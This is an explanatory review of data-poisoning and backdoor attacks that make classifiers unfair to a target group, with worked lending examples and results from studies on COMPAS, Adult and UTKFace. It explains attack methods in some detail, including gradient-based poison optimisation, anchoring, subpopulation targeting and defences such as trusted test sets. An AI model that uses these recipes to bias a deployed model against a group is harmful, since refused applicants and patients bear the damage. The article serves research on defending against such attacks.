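# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on the fairness of machine learning in credit, medicine and other high-stakes uses

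## What does it mean to attack a model's fairness?

An attack on a model's fairness is a deliberate change to a machine learning model, or to its training data, that makes the model's decisions worse for one group of people. A lender's model might refuse loans to more women who would have repaid them, or a program that reads chest X-rays might miss more disease in poorer patients. Most research on machine learning security concerns attackers who want a model to fail as often as possible, or to fail on a few chosen cases. An attacker on fairness wants the model to fail for one group, the *target group*, while working well enough for everyone else that its owner keeps using it.

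In this work, "fair" has a narrow statistical meaning. Researchers compare how often a model decides in people's favour, or how often it errs, in different groups. An attacker can shift these rates and an auditor can measure them, but measuring them does not settle whether a given difference is unjust, which is a moral and legal question.

### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker gets in

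Most of the models at issue are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", or "pneumonia" and "no finding". A developer trains the model on past records. Each record has *features* (an income, a length of employment, the pixels of an X-ray) and a *label*, the recorded outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *parameters*, to reduce a *loss*, a score that grows with the errors. The developer then tests the model on records held back from training and, if the results are good enough, uses it on new people whose outcomes are not yet known.

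An attacker can exploit two properties of this procedure. The algorithm treats the labels as correct, because it has no other information about who repaid. The loss is also normally an average over all records, so a group that supplies a tenth of the records has roughly a tenth of the weight.

*Data poisoning* means changing, adding or withholding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Its simplest form is *label flipping*, which alters only the recorded outcome. An attacker may instead alter features or insert invented records. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a realistic attacker may be unable to forge loan applications but may belong to an organisation that chooses which applications enter the training data. This attacker can bias the data by keeping some applications and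 dropping others, without falsifying any. The paper compares this attacker with a stronger one who also influences past decisions, and therefore labels.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Clean data* here means data the attacker has not touched. Several papers, including one by Chang and colleagues, instead report the ratio of poisoned to clean records, which makes attacks look larger. A ratio of 0.1 is a poisoning rate of about 9%, and a ratio of 1 is a rate of 50%.

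An attacker can also target the model itself. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone controls the model's parameters. It adds that an attacker may tamper with the training code or the open-source libraries it relies on. How much of this is possible depends on how the owner obtained the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) survey more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and describe three cases. The owner may train the model from scratch on data gathered from outside, download a ready-made model and adapt it ("fine-tuning"), or hand the whole training job to another company. In the last case the supplier can do anything, and the customer can protect itself by checking the model's accuracy on data of its own.

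Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison a model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that poisoning can affect any classifier whose owner updates it with data collected during use. *Federated learning*, in which several organisations send model updates rather than data to a server that combines them, lets any participant send a harmful update.

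A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a word, a mark on an image or a combination of field values. In the usual version, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them all the same chosen label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor, and a model with a backdoor that works against only one group can pass a fairness test. The attacker has to control something in both the training and the later inputs.

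Other attackers leave the training alone and alter inputs after deployment, which security researchers call evasion. For instance, they may change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the classifier's answer. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) found that, on commonly used models, two well-known evasion attacks succeed more easily against some parts of a population than others. But an evasion attacker has to alter each input, whereas poisoning can harm every later member of the target group without further action by the attacker.

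Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything: the training data, the type of model and its settings. Researchers study this as the worst case, and few real attackers would know this much. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of the model's workings and usually builds a substitute. He collects similar data, trains his own model on it, and designs poisoned records that damage that model, relying on them to damage the real one too. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) tests both kinds of attack. Its black-box attacker had data from the same source as the victim's and sent no queries to the victim's model while designing the attack. NIST would call this "gray-box", since having similar data is already a form of knowledge. The labels vary from paper to paper, so it helps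 to check what each attacker actually had. When the substitute and target are similar, these attacks transfer often enough that keeping a model secret is weak protection by itself.

### Measuring the difference between groups

The measures need a little notation. Let Y be the true outcome (1 for a borrower who would repay) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for approval). Call the advantaged group A and the disadvantaged group D. For either group, the *selection rate* S is the share who receive the favourable decision. The *true positive rate* TPR is the share approved among those who would repay, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1), and the *false positive rate* FPR is the share approved among those who would not, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0). Then:

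- demographic parity gap = |S(A) − S(D)|
- disparate impact ratio = S(D) / S(A)
- equal opportunity gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(D)|
- equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(A) − TPR(D)| and |FPR(A) − FPR(D)|

In medicine, the positive class is usually the disease, and the most important measure is the *false negative rate*, the share of people with the disease whom the model marks as free of it. This rate equals 1 − TPR and, in diagnosis, is also called the underdiagnosis rate.

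Chang and colleagues define the equalized odds gap using error rates rather than approval rates. They compare how often the model is wrong about each group, separately for people whose true outcome is positive and people whose true outcome is negative. The gap is the same size under either definition, because the error rate among people who would repay is 1 − TPR.

The names of fairness measures are less settled than their formulas. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the literature on attacks has the same problem. EOD values from different papers may not be comparable, because the abbreviation stands for the equal opportunity gap in Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, and for the equalized odds gap in Chan and Tong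 (2025), *Adversarial Bias*. Solans and colleagues use a third quantity, the average of the two differences, whereas the equalized odds gap is the larger of the two.

The usual threshold for the disparate impact ratio, 0.8, comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation. Under that rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule was written for hiring, not lending, and its legal standing is now uncertain even in hiring. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. According to the National Law Review, the employment commission's agenda projected a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines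 for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, but the article appeared before any such rule was issued. Researchers still use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and the four-fifths rule's legal status does not affect how they calculate the ratio.

A developer can also build a fairness measure into training by adding a *fairness constraint*, which requires some gap to stay below a set limit while the algorithm reduces the loss. The algorithm can check that requirement only on the data it has, including the poisoned records.

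### A lender with 10,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives applications from 9,000 members of a majority and 1,000 members of a minority. Its model approves 60% of the majority and 54% of the minority, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90, which is above the threshold. An attack then cuts the minority's approval rate to 40% and leaves the majority's unchanged, so the ratio drops to 0.67. Total approvals fall from 5,940 to 5,800, or from 59.4% to 58.0% of applicants. A manager who watches the overall approval rate would see a dip of 1.4 points, which a slow month or a change in the applicant pool could also produce.

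The overall approval rate falls only slightly because it changes by the group's share of applicants times the change within the group, here 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the same fall would lower the overall rate by 0.14 points. An attacker could remove even this drop by making the model approve 140 more majority applicants. Total approvals would then be unchanged, and the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.65.

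Accuracy behaves the same way. Calculating it requires knowing who would have repaid, so suppose that 6,000 majority and 600 minority applicants would have. The clean model approves 85% of them in each group, along with 300 majority and 30 minority applicants who would default. Suppose also that all 140 lost approvals belonged to people who would have repaid. The second column of figures below shows the result. In the last column, the attacker has also altered the test data to mark those 140 people as defaulters.

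| | Before the attack | After, true outcomes | After, altered test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 59.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.8% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity gap | 6 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 23.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 2.5 points | 23.3 points | 4.6 points |
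| Minority false negative rate | 15.0% | 38.3% | 19.6% |

Before the attack, the model has an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 6 points, because the groups repay at different rates. After the attack, the model refuses more than a third of the creditworthy minority applicants, up from 15%, and its overall accuracy is 1.4 points lower. No single measure defines a model's fairness. The standard textbook, *Fairness and machine learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, has a chapter on the formal criteria and how they relate.

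If the attacker has altered the test labels, the accuracy loss disappears, and so does most of the equal opportunity gap, because the wrongly refused applicants now count as correctly refused. Only the measures that don't use outcomes still show the full change. It is therefore important to have a *trusted test set*, whose records and labels come from a source the attacker could not reach.

The lender's case favours the attacker, but some attacks on fairness are easier to notice. NIST observes that poisoning meant to ruin a model for everybody usually shows up in standard performance figures. An attack on fairness can show up there too if it uses enough poisoned records. Chan and Tong write that their attack may go unnoticed where nobody monitors the attacked group. Yet at their highest dose, with as many poisoned records as clean ones, accuracy fell by 18 to 42 points in eleven of twelve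 combinations of dataset and model. Any owner who tested accuracy would notice. Their attack pushes one group towards approval and the other towards refusal, so no untouched majority remains to dilute the damage. An attack is harder to detect when it targets a small group and uses fewer poisoned records.

A small group may also take fewer poisoned records to attack. NIST describes a related technique, subpopulation poisoning, which targets everyone who shares certain features and requires a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of that group.

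### Attack or accident?

Models can also treat groups unequally when nobody has attacked them. The past decisions they learn from may have been discriminatory, the records may include few people from some groups, or the people who assign labels may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Solans and colleagues give the example of annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour. In an attack, someone causes the harm deliberately, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest two motives: to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed decisions on credit and loans. An attacker trying to discredit an agency wants people to discover the disparity eventually, while one seeking profit would rather it stayed hidden.

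An attacker's intent leaves no trace in the model. Suppose a clerk has for years recorded late payments by minority borrowers as defaults, out of habit or prejudice, and an insider elsewhere changes exactly the same entries in a single evening to make the model unfair. The two training files are identical, so the same algorithm, run with the same random settings, produces the same parameters and the same refusals. Examining the finished model therefore cannot reveal whether the clerk or the insider was responsible. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as access logs, earlier copies of the data or the original payment records.

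In practice the two will often differ somewhat, because an institution's errors follow its routines, while an attacker picks records for their effect and so needs fewer. Attackers in the research literature also take care that these records do not look odd. Solans and colleagues keep each poisoned record within the range of values in the real data, and Mehrabi and colleagues use only records that an anomaly detector would accept. A backdoor is harder to explain as an accident, since few innocent processes would link an arbitrary mark to a refusal, although classifiers do sometimes rely on irrelevant cues that happen to accompany a label.

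Whether unfairness comes from a mistake or an attack makes no difference to a refused applicant, but it matters to the lender, because a corrected mistake stays corrected, whereas an attacker can return and adapt to the repair. Poisoning techniques can also be used to reduce unfairness. Solans and colleagues cite work in which researchers use much the same mathematics to make a model fairer by adding "antidote" records to its training set.

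### From accuracy to fairness

Poisoning attacks are older than the concern with fairness. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. It dates the next landmark to 2008, when researchers degraded a spam filter by feeding it spam full of words from legitimate mail. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, set the pattern for later research. They attacked a classifier then in wide use, and used optimisation to find the record that, once added to the training data, makes the retrained model err most on other data. One such record raised the error rate on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%, according to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Backdoor attacks followed in 2017 with BadNets, an attack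 on image classifiers.

For eight years after the 2012 paper, attackers in this literature mostly tried to cause errors, regardless of whom those errors affected. In 2020 Solans and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Mehrabi and colleagues each published poisoning attacks that bear on fairness. Biggio co-wrote both the 2012 paper and the one by Solans and colleagues, and the method stayed almost the same. The attacker still searches for the records that do the most damage after retraining, but now maximises a difference between two groups.

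## How can a few altered training records make a model unfair?

A classifier uses the same parameters to decide everyone's case. When an attacker adds a record to the training data, the training algorithm adjusts those parameters to fit it, which changes decisions about people whose own records the attacker didn't alter.

### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

Solans and colleagues write the attacker's search for harmful records as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training. Let x be the features of a poisoned record, θ the model's parameters and T the training loss. The model's owner, unaware of the poison, computes

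θ*(x) = the θ that gives the lowest T on the clean data plus x.

In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x to make U(θ*(x)) as large as possible, where U is his own score for the unfairness of the trained model, calculated on clean records he has kept aside. He can influence θ only by changing x, because training determines θ.

The disparate impact ratio would be an awkward choice for U, because it changes only when somebody crosses from approval to refusal, and most small changes to x move nobody across. Solans and colleagues use a smoother score. The attacker relabels his own records, marking every member of the disadvantaged group D "approve" and every member of the advantaged group A "refuse", regardless of the truth. Then

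U = (sum of the model's losses over D) + λ × (sum of the model's losses over A),

where λ is the number of people in D divided by the number in A, so that both groups carry equal weight. A model that scores badly against these labels is one that refuses D and approves A, so raising U widens the gap.

The attacker now needs to know how U responds to a small change in x. In a linear classifier, x affects U only through the trained parameters, so the answer has two parts: how U responds to θ, which is easy to calculate, and how θ* responds to x. He could find the second by retraining after every tiny change, but that would be slow. There is a shortcut. When training has finished, the slope of T is zero in every direction, since otherwise the algorithm would have kept going. Nudging x upsets this balance, and θ* has to move just far enough to restore it. If T rises steeply around its minimum,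 the parameters barely move, and if T is shallow there, they move a lot. In symbols,

dU/dx = − (∂²T/∂x∂θ) (∂²T/∂θ²)⁻¹ (∂U/∂θ).

The first factor measures how much the nudge upsets the balance, the second corrects for the steepness of T, and the third converts the resulting shift in θ into a change in U. The attacker moves x a small step in the direction that raises U, keeping each feature within the range found in real data, and repeats until U stops rising.

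If the search starts from a poisoned record that the model already classifies correctly, that record may have no effect on the trained model. The slope is then zero and the search cannot progress. Solans and colleagues therefore start from real records with the label flipped. The method also needs the trained parameters to change smoothly as x changes.

### What happened on the COMPAS data

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 invented records and on COMPAS, a dataset that fairness researchers often use. The news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS in 2016. It covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, and gives each person's criminal history, race and gender, and whether police rearrested them within two years.

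As the number of poisoned records grew, the demographic parity gap widened and accuracy fell more modestly. The poisoned model wrongly gave unfavourable predictions to more of the disadvantaged group and favourable ones to more of the advantaged group. The results are published only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. On the invented data, the attacks did more damage where the groups already differed more.

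For comparison, the researchers also ran a conventional attack that tries only to lower accuracy, and it affected fairness far less. An attacker who wants errors of any kind has no reason to concentrate them in one group, so defenses against ordinary poisoning may not have been designed to prevent unfairness.

Solans and colleagues tested an attacker who knew less about the target model and had to build the attack on a substitute. This attack worked much like the white-box version up to about 20% poison. Beyond that it became erratic, sometimes producing a more unfair model but also cutting accuracy enough for an owner to notice.

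They then optimised the poison against logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and added it to the training data of other kinds of model. It transferred well to support vector machines, both linear and non-linear, and to naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. It harmed decision trees and random forests (large collections of trees) less. Many lenders use tree models, but this result offers them little reassurance, because the poison was designed for a different model and later attacks suit trees better.

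### Copying, sampling and relabelling

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two attacks. Their *influence attack* also follows a gradient through training, but uses a different measure of unfairness:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ).

Here z records which group a person belongs to, z̄ is its average, and d is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. The sum is the covariance between group and distance. It is near zero when the average signed distance is about the same for both groups. The attacker tries to make this covariance large, whereas fairness researchers had proposed keeping it small during training. He can also add a term for accuracy, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

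The *anchoring attack* adds records that match real ones but carry the opposite label, and it uses no gradient. Suppose a woman with a particular income and work history repaid her loan. The attacker adds several women with the same features and marks them all as defaulters. Most training records with those features now show defaults, so the classifier tends to shift its boundary and refuse her and women like her. The attacker also adds men who match real defaulters and marks them as having repaid. The attacker can pick the original people, called anchor points, at random or choose those with many similar neighbours, hoping to affect more people at once.

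Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks with gender as the sensitive attribute and poisoning rates of up to 50%. Besides COMPAS, they used German Credit, which classifies people as good or bad credit risks, and Drug Consumption, which records whether people have ever used cocaine. The influence attack widened the gaps most, and an accuracy-only attack again had little effect on fairness. Both new attacks usually outperformed the one from Solans and colleagues, although for this comparison they put that paper's loss function into a different attack procedure instead of running the original algorithm.

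Mehrabi and colleagues also published curves only, but Chan and Tong later reran the anchoring attacks and gave numbers. For each attack they generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records and kept the best, judged either by the accuracy of the resulting model or by its unfairness. With logistic regression on COMPAS and a poisoning rate of 50%, random anchoring gave these results:

| How the attacker chose among candidates | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
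|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +15.5 points | +33.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Greatest unfairness | +60.8 points | +66.5 points | −13.4 points |

The first row is the clearest case in this literature of serious harm with almost no loss of accuracy. The harm depends on the model, however. Against decision trees, the same family of attacks changed the demographic parity gap by between −14 and +3 points, and in most cases the poisoned tree treated the groups slightly more equally.

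In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker with a smaller budget who targets models trained under fairness constraints. They compared attackers who could select genuine records from a pool, select records after some labels had been randomly flipped, or select records that each had one feature altered. At each step, the attacker adds the candidate that most increases a weighted sum of the model's error and its fairness gap, counting the poison already added, and then updates the model slightly. The weight ranges from 0, which targets only fairness, to 1, which targets only accuracy. Because the attacker never retrains the model from scratch, the search took 9 to 17 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 19 to 92 minutes for three established attacks.

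The standard poisoning rate was 9%, or about 211 added records. One model under attack was trained to keep its equalized odds gap below a set limit. Without poisoning, its accuracy was 95.0% and its gap was 0.108. An attacker who altered features solely to make the model less fair raised the gap to 0.195 and lowered accuracy to 90.8%. Altering features solely to reduce accuracy lowered it to 82.8%, but also shrank the gap to 0.063. A second model adjusted its decisions after training. An attacker who only chose among genuine records doubled that model's gap from 0.095 to 0.190 and reduced its accuracy from 87.7% to 75.3%.

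The 95% accuracy on clean data is far above what models ordinarily reach on COMPAS, because Van and colleagues left the hardest records out of the clean data. They first trained a model on all the data, then drew the clean training and test records from the 60% that were easiest for it. The hardest 40% went into the attacker's pool. Part of the damage therefore came from putting hard records back into the data. Even hard records chosen at random lowered the first victim model's accuracy to 91.5%. At a quarter of the standard dose, with the weight set mostly towards accuracy, selecting genuine records lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and didn't change the fairness gap.

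### An attack without gradients

Chan and Tong's method, published in November 2025, works on models whose training has no usable gradient. It starts from the most unfair classifier possible, which approves everyone in the advantaged group and refuses everyone else, so its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are both 1.

They prove that an attacker who can add unlimited training records can force naive Bayes into this behaviour. For each outcome, naive Bayes multiplies how common the outcome is by how common the applicant's group and each of the applicant's other features are among people with that outcome. It then picks the outcome with the larger product. The attacker adds records of advantaged people marked "approve" and disadvantaged people marked "refuse", balanced so that both outcomes are equally common, with the other features drawn at random. As these records accumulate, the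 other features lose their connection with the outcome and group membership predicts it more strongly, until the group term outweighs everything else.

In practice an attacker can add only a limited number of records, so Chan and Tong's attack adds those with the most effect. The attacker trains his own model, looks for real people whom it doesn't yet treat according to their group, and adds copies of their records to the training data with the label he wants. He then retrains the model and repeats the search.

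When the training data held as many poisoned records as clean ones, the attack widened the demographic parity gap by 11 to 79 points across three datasets and four kinds of model. Decision trees had resisted the earlier attacks, which were not designed for them, but this one widened their gap by 58 to 78 points. The smallest increase was on COMPAS with k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training records. That model also lost the least accuracy.

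Chan and Tong call their poison a "small fraction" of the data and say it often reduces accuracy only slightly more than earlier attacks do, but neither description fits at this dose. Accuracy falls sharply because the attack aims to make the model decide purely by group. In their COMPAS training data, the favourable outcome applies to 65% of the 1,095 people in the advantaged group and 53% of the 4,676 in the other. A model that decided purely by group would therefore be right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A careful attacker would stop well short of that goal. The attack also benefits from a victim model that receives group membership as an input and from an attacker's model that matches the victim's. Chan and Tong leave the case where the two models differ for future work.

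### Choosing a smaller group

The attacks described so far divide everyone into two groups. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who picks a narrower target. This attacker can only add records. He doesn't know the victim model's parameters or exact training data, but he has similar data of his own and, in most experiments, knows the type of model.

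The attacker can define the target group in two ways. With *FeatureMatch*, he names its characteristics, such as race, gender and education. With *ClusterMatch*, he has no particular people in mind. He trains his own neural network and runs a clustering algorithm on its internal representations of the records, sorting them into, say, 100 groups that the network treats as similar. In either case, he takes records from the chosen group, flips their labels and adds them to the training data. The attack succeeds if the error rate rises a lot on records from the group that he has never seen, and only a little on records from outside it.

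Jagielski and colleagues measure the dose of poison relative to the size of the targeted group, so a dose of 2 means two poisoned records for each genuine member. The poisoned records can still be a tiny share of the whole dataset. In one experiment on classifying gender in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, adding 29 poisoned images to 7,000, a poisoning rate of 0.4%, raised the error rate in one cluster by 50 percentage points.

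The groups that matter most for fairness were harder to damage, but still vulnerable. On Adult, a dataset drawn from US census records, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. At a dose of 2, its accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Across the five worst-hit groups at that dose, the error rate rose by an average of 19.5 percentage points with FeatureMatch and 36.7 with ClusterMatch. An attacker willing to target any vulnerable cluster does more damage than one targeting a particular demographic group.

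Removing the group column from a dataset doesn't prevent attacks like FeatureMatch, because the model can infer the group from other features. In the UTKFace experiments, the network received only pixels, with no field for race or age. FeatureMatch still cut accuracy from 100% to 60% for one group defined by age and by Latino or Middle Eastern background, and by 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

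Damage outside the target group was small, typically about 1.5 points and at most 2.9 in the main comparison. However, the main results come from the worst one, five or ten groups out of many, and the groups are small. Taking the maximum of many noisy measurements overstates the typical effect. The Latino and Middle Eastern group lost exactly 40 points at all three doses, which may mean that it had only a handful of test images. Some attacks failed. A partly retrained language model that classified film reviews lost only about 3 points of accuracy in the five worst clusters at a dose of 1.

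Jagielski and colleagues then tried several existing defences. One, TRIM, repeatedly discards the records that fit the model worst and retrains. It eliminated a 48-point rise in error in one UTKFace cluster, but in another the rise grew from 24 points to 26. TRIM can backfire because once the model fits the poisoned records in a group, the genuine records fit badly and TRIM discards them. Another defence found every poisoned image, but removed a quarter of the training set along with them and left the group's error rate almost as high as before.

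### When the data cannot settle the matter

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no defence of this kind can work. They assume that the population consists of k non-overlapping groups and that the learner gives everyone in a group the same yes-or-no answer. They also assume that the learner looks only at the labels of that group's own training records and chooses the answer that produces the fewest errors.

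The attacker finds the group with the fewest records, copies them all and flips the labels of the copies. Each original record now has a copy with the opposite label, and the learner has no basis for preferring the originals. The training file would look the same if the flipped labels were true and the original labels were forged, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. If the attacker added one more poisoned record, most of the group's records would be poisoned.

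The attack takes a modest number of poisoned records. If n records are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them, so about n/k poisoned records are enough. The attacker needs fewer if the groups are unequal. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 records in five groups, the smallest making up 1% of the population. The general bound is 200 poisoned records, but 20 are enough with a probability above 99%.

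The argument is sound for the learners it describes, but it applies to real models only to the extent that they resemble those learners. Nearest-neighbour methods and some very large linear models do decide locally in this way, and some evidence suggests that neural networks do too. The models in the experiments seem to fit the description only partly. A model that simply followed the majority in each group would have had zero accuracy at a dose of 2, when poisoned records outnumbered genuine ones two to one, but no group's accuracy fell that far.

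The theorem also covers only defences that work from the training data alone. A person who can check which labels are true can tell the two worlds apart. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but note that somebody has to know which groups to look at. That may be manageable when only a few attributes are recorded, but an attacker using ClusterMatch can target a group that has no name.

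### Why some groups are easier to attack

The attack in the theorem needs fewer records for a smaller group, but Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* that group size didn't predict vulnerability for the linear model they studied. They formed 4,338 groups from the Adult data by combining up to three characteristics, and kept only the members who earned $50,000 or less. Without poisoning, the model already misclassified at least half of the people in 1,602 groups. For the other 2,736, they searched for the smallest amount of poison that would make it misclassify half the group.

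The amount of poisoned data needed varied widely between groups. It correlated strongly with how much worse the clean data is fit by the best-fitting model that gets at least half the group wrong than by the clean model. If the difference is small, the group is easy to attack. The amount needed did not correlate strongly with the group's size or with the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group.

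The number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends partly on where the targeted group lies in the data. A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, so an attacker who wants a group misclassified has to move the boundary across it. If the group lies at the edge of the data, the boundary can cross it without misclassifying many other people. If other people surround the group, the shift misclassifies them too. Their correctly labelled records counteract the shift during training, so the attacker needs more poisoned records. A small group in the middle of a large one can therefore take many poisoned records to attack.

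This property is hard to guess from a description of the people. Rose and colleagues compare two groups of women in clerical jobs. The groups are of similar size, and the clean model classifies both perfectly. The census lists the women's household relationship as "unmarried" in the first group and "not in family" in the second. Attacking the first group took 2 poisoned records per 100 clean ones, and attacking the second took 7. An attack is easier when more people with the same characteristics have the opposite label, but groups that match on this measure still differ a good deal in how easy they are to attack. An auditor who tests a few obvious categories could easily miss the most vulnerable group.

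These attacks made the model overestimate the incomes of low earners, which in lending would mean too many approvals. The results are better evidence of how easily an attacker can change decisions about a group than of how much effort it would take to get more people refused.

A model with more parameters can fit its decision boundary more closely around a small group. This helps it learn unusual cases correctly, but it also helps an attacker corrupt them without affecting similar cases. Jagielski and colleagues found this effect on UTKFace when they trained the same network in two ways. When they trained only its last layer, about 8,000 parameters, a dose of 1 raised the error rate in the five worst clusters by 13 points on average. When they trained all 134 million parameters, the rate rose by 38.5 points. The fully trained network was more accurate on clean data, so its owner would have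 had good reason to prefer it.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text classifiers and found larger models significantly more vulnerable. They also extend the impossibility argument from the smallest group to any group, showing that if a learner decides entirely by group, an attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels controls the learner's answer for that group. The theorem covers only this exact case, but they expect much the same of learners that come close to it. They think larger models are more vulnerable because they memorise rare examples more readily and so treat small groups more independently of everyone else. Rose and colleagues' geometry also suggests that measurements on linear models probably understate the exposure of larger ones, since a group that is hard to reach with a straight line may be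 easy to reach with a flexible one.

### What each attack needs

Much of this evidence rests on small, old datasets. German Credit dates from 1994 and has 1,000 people, with only 200 used for testing, so one person changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. The Adult data come from a census of the same period, and COMPAS covers one county in Florida. None of these experiments attacked a system in actual use. The largest gaps between men and women come from poisoning rates of 50%, which few real attackers could reach. The results at lower rates, from Van et al., Jagielski et al. and Rose et al., better indicate what an insider or a dishonest data supplier might achieve.

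In the table, poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poison used | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues, COMPAS | Features and labels of added records | Varied; erratic above about 20% when built on a substitute model | Wider gaps with a modest loss of accuracy |
| Mehrabi and colleagues, random anchoring, as rerun by Chan and Tong on COMPAS | Added copies of real people with flipped labels | 50% | Demographic parity gap +15.5 points, accuracy −0.3; or +60.8 and −13.4 |
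| Van and colleagues, COMPAS | Which genuine records enter the data | 9% | Equalized odds gap from 0.095 to 0.190, accuracy from 87.7% to 75.3% |
| Van and colleagues, COMPAS | One feature of each added record | 9% | Equalized odds gap from 0.108 to 0.195, accuracy from 95.0% to 90.8% |
| Chan and Tong, three datasets | Added copies of real people, labelled by group | 50% | Demographic parity gap +11 to +79 points, accuracy −4 to −42 |
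| Jagielski and colleagues, Adult, group chosen by features | Added records with flipped labels | 2 per genuine group member | Accuracy for Black women with a high school diploma from 91.4% to 76.7% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, UTKFace, group chosen by clustering | Added images with flipped labels | 0.4% (29 images) | Error rate in the worst cluster +50 points |
| Rose and colleagues, Adult, two similar groups | Features and labels of added records | About 2% and 6.5% | Half of the group misclassified |

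## Does training a model to be fair make it easier to poison?

Most of the attacks described so far work on models whose owners did nothing about fairness. Adding a fairness constraint can make poisoning more harmful, as Chang and colleagues found for equalized odds. On COMPAS, stricter constraints made poisoning more damaging to accuracy, and the models with the strictest constraints ended up treating the groups less equally than a model with no constraint. Later theoretical work narrows that finding, showing that the harm from a constraint depends on which measure it equalises, and that a constraint helps against some kinds of faulty data.

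### How a small group gains influence

Ordinary training gives every record the same weight. An equalized odds constraint compares error rates between groups, and each record has more effect on the rate of a small group because that group has fewer records. Chang and colleagues' COMPAS training data contain about 2,111 records. About 670 people in the larger group have the positive label, compared with about 150 in the smaller group. One more misclassified person with that label changes the true positive rate by about 0.15 percentage points in the larger group and 0.66 in the smaller.

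At a poison-to-clean ratio of 0.1, the attacker can add 211 records. Suppose he adds them all to the smaller group, labels them positive, and chooses records that the model gets wrong. The model then correctly classifies only 152 of the 363 positives in that group's training data, or 42%, but nearly all of those in the larger group. If the algorithm can't learn the poison, it can satisfy the constraint only by misclassifying more of the larger group's positives, until the rate there is also 42%. On clean data, the smaller group's rate returns to almost 100%, while the larger group's stays at 42%. The rates were equal in training but now differ by 58 percentage points, and the model misclassifies an extra 18% of all people.

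In the experiments, the attacker picks records one at a time by a weighted sum of loss and fairness gap, much as in Van and colleagues' later attack, instead of following this recipe directly. He estimates each record's effect on the gap as if he had filled his whole budget with copies of it. This is an approximation, because the gap depends on the whole dataset and can't be divided exactly among individual records. On COMPAS, most of the records he chose came from the smaller group and had that group's rarer label.

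### What happened on COMPAS

Chang and colleagues compared an unconstrained model with three fair ones. One fair model had to keep its equalized odds gap on the training data below 0.1, and another had to keep it below 0.01. For the third, the researchers adjusted an ordinary model's decisions after training until that gap was zero. The attacker could only choose which genuine records to add. The table gives averages over 100 runs at a poison-to-clean ratio of 0.1, measured on clean test data.

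| Model | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy, attacked | Equalized odds gap, unattacked | Equalized odds gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gap below 0.1 in training | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Gap below 0.01 in training | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
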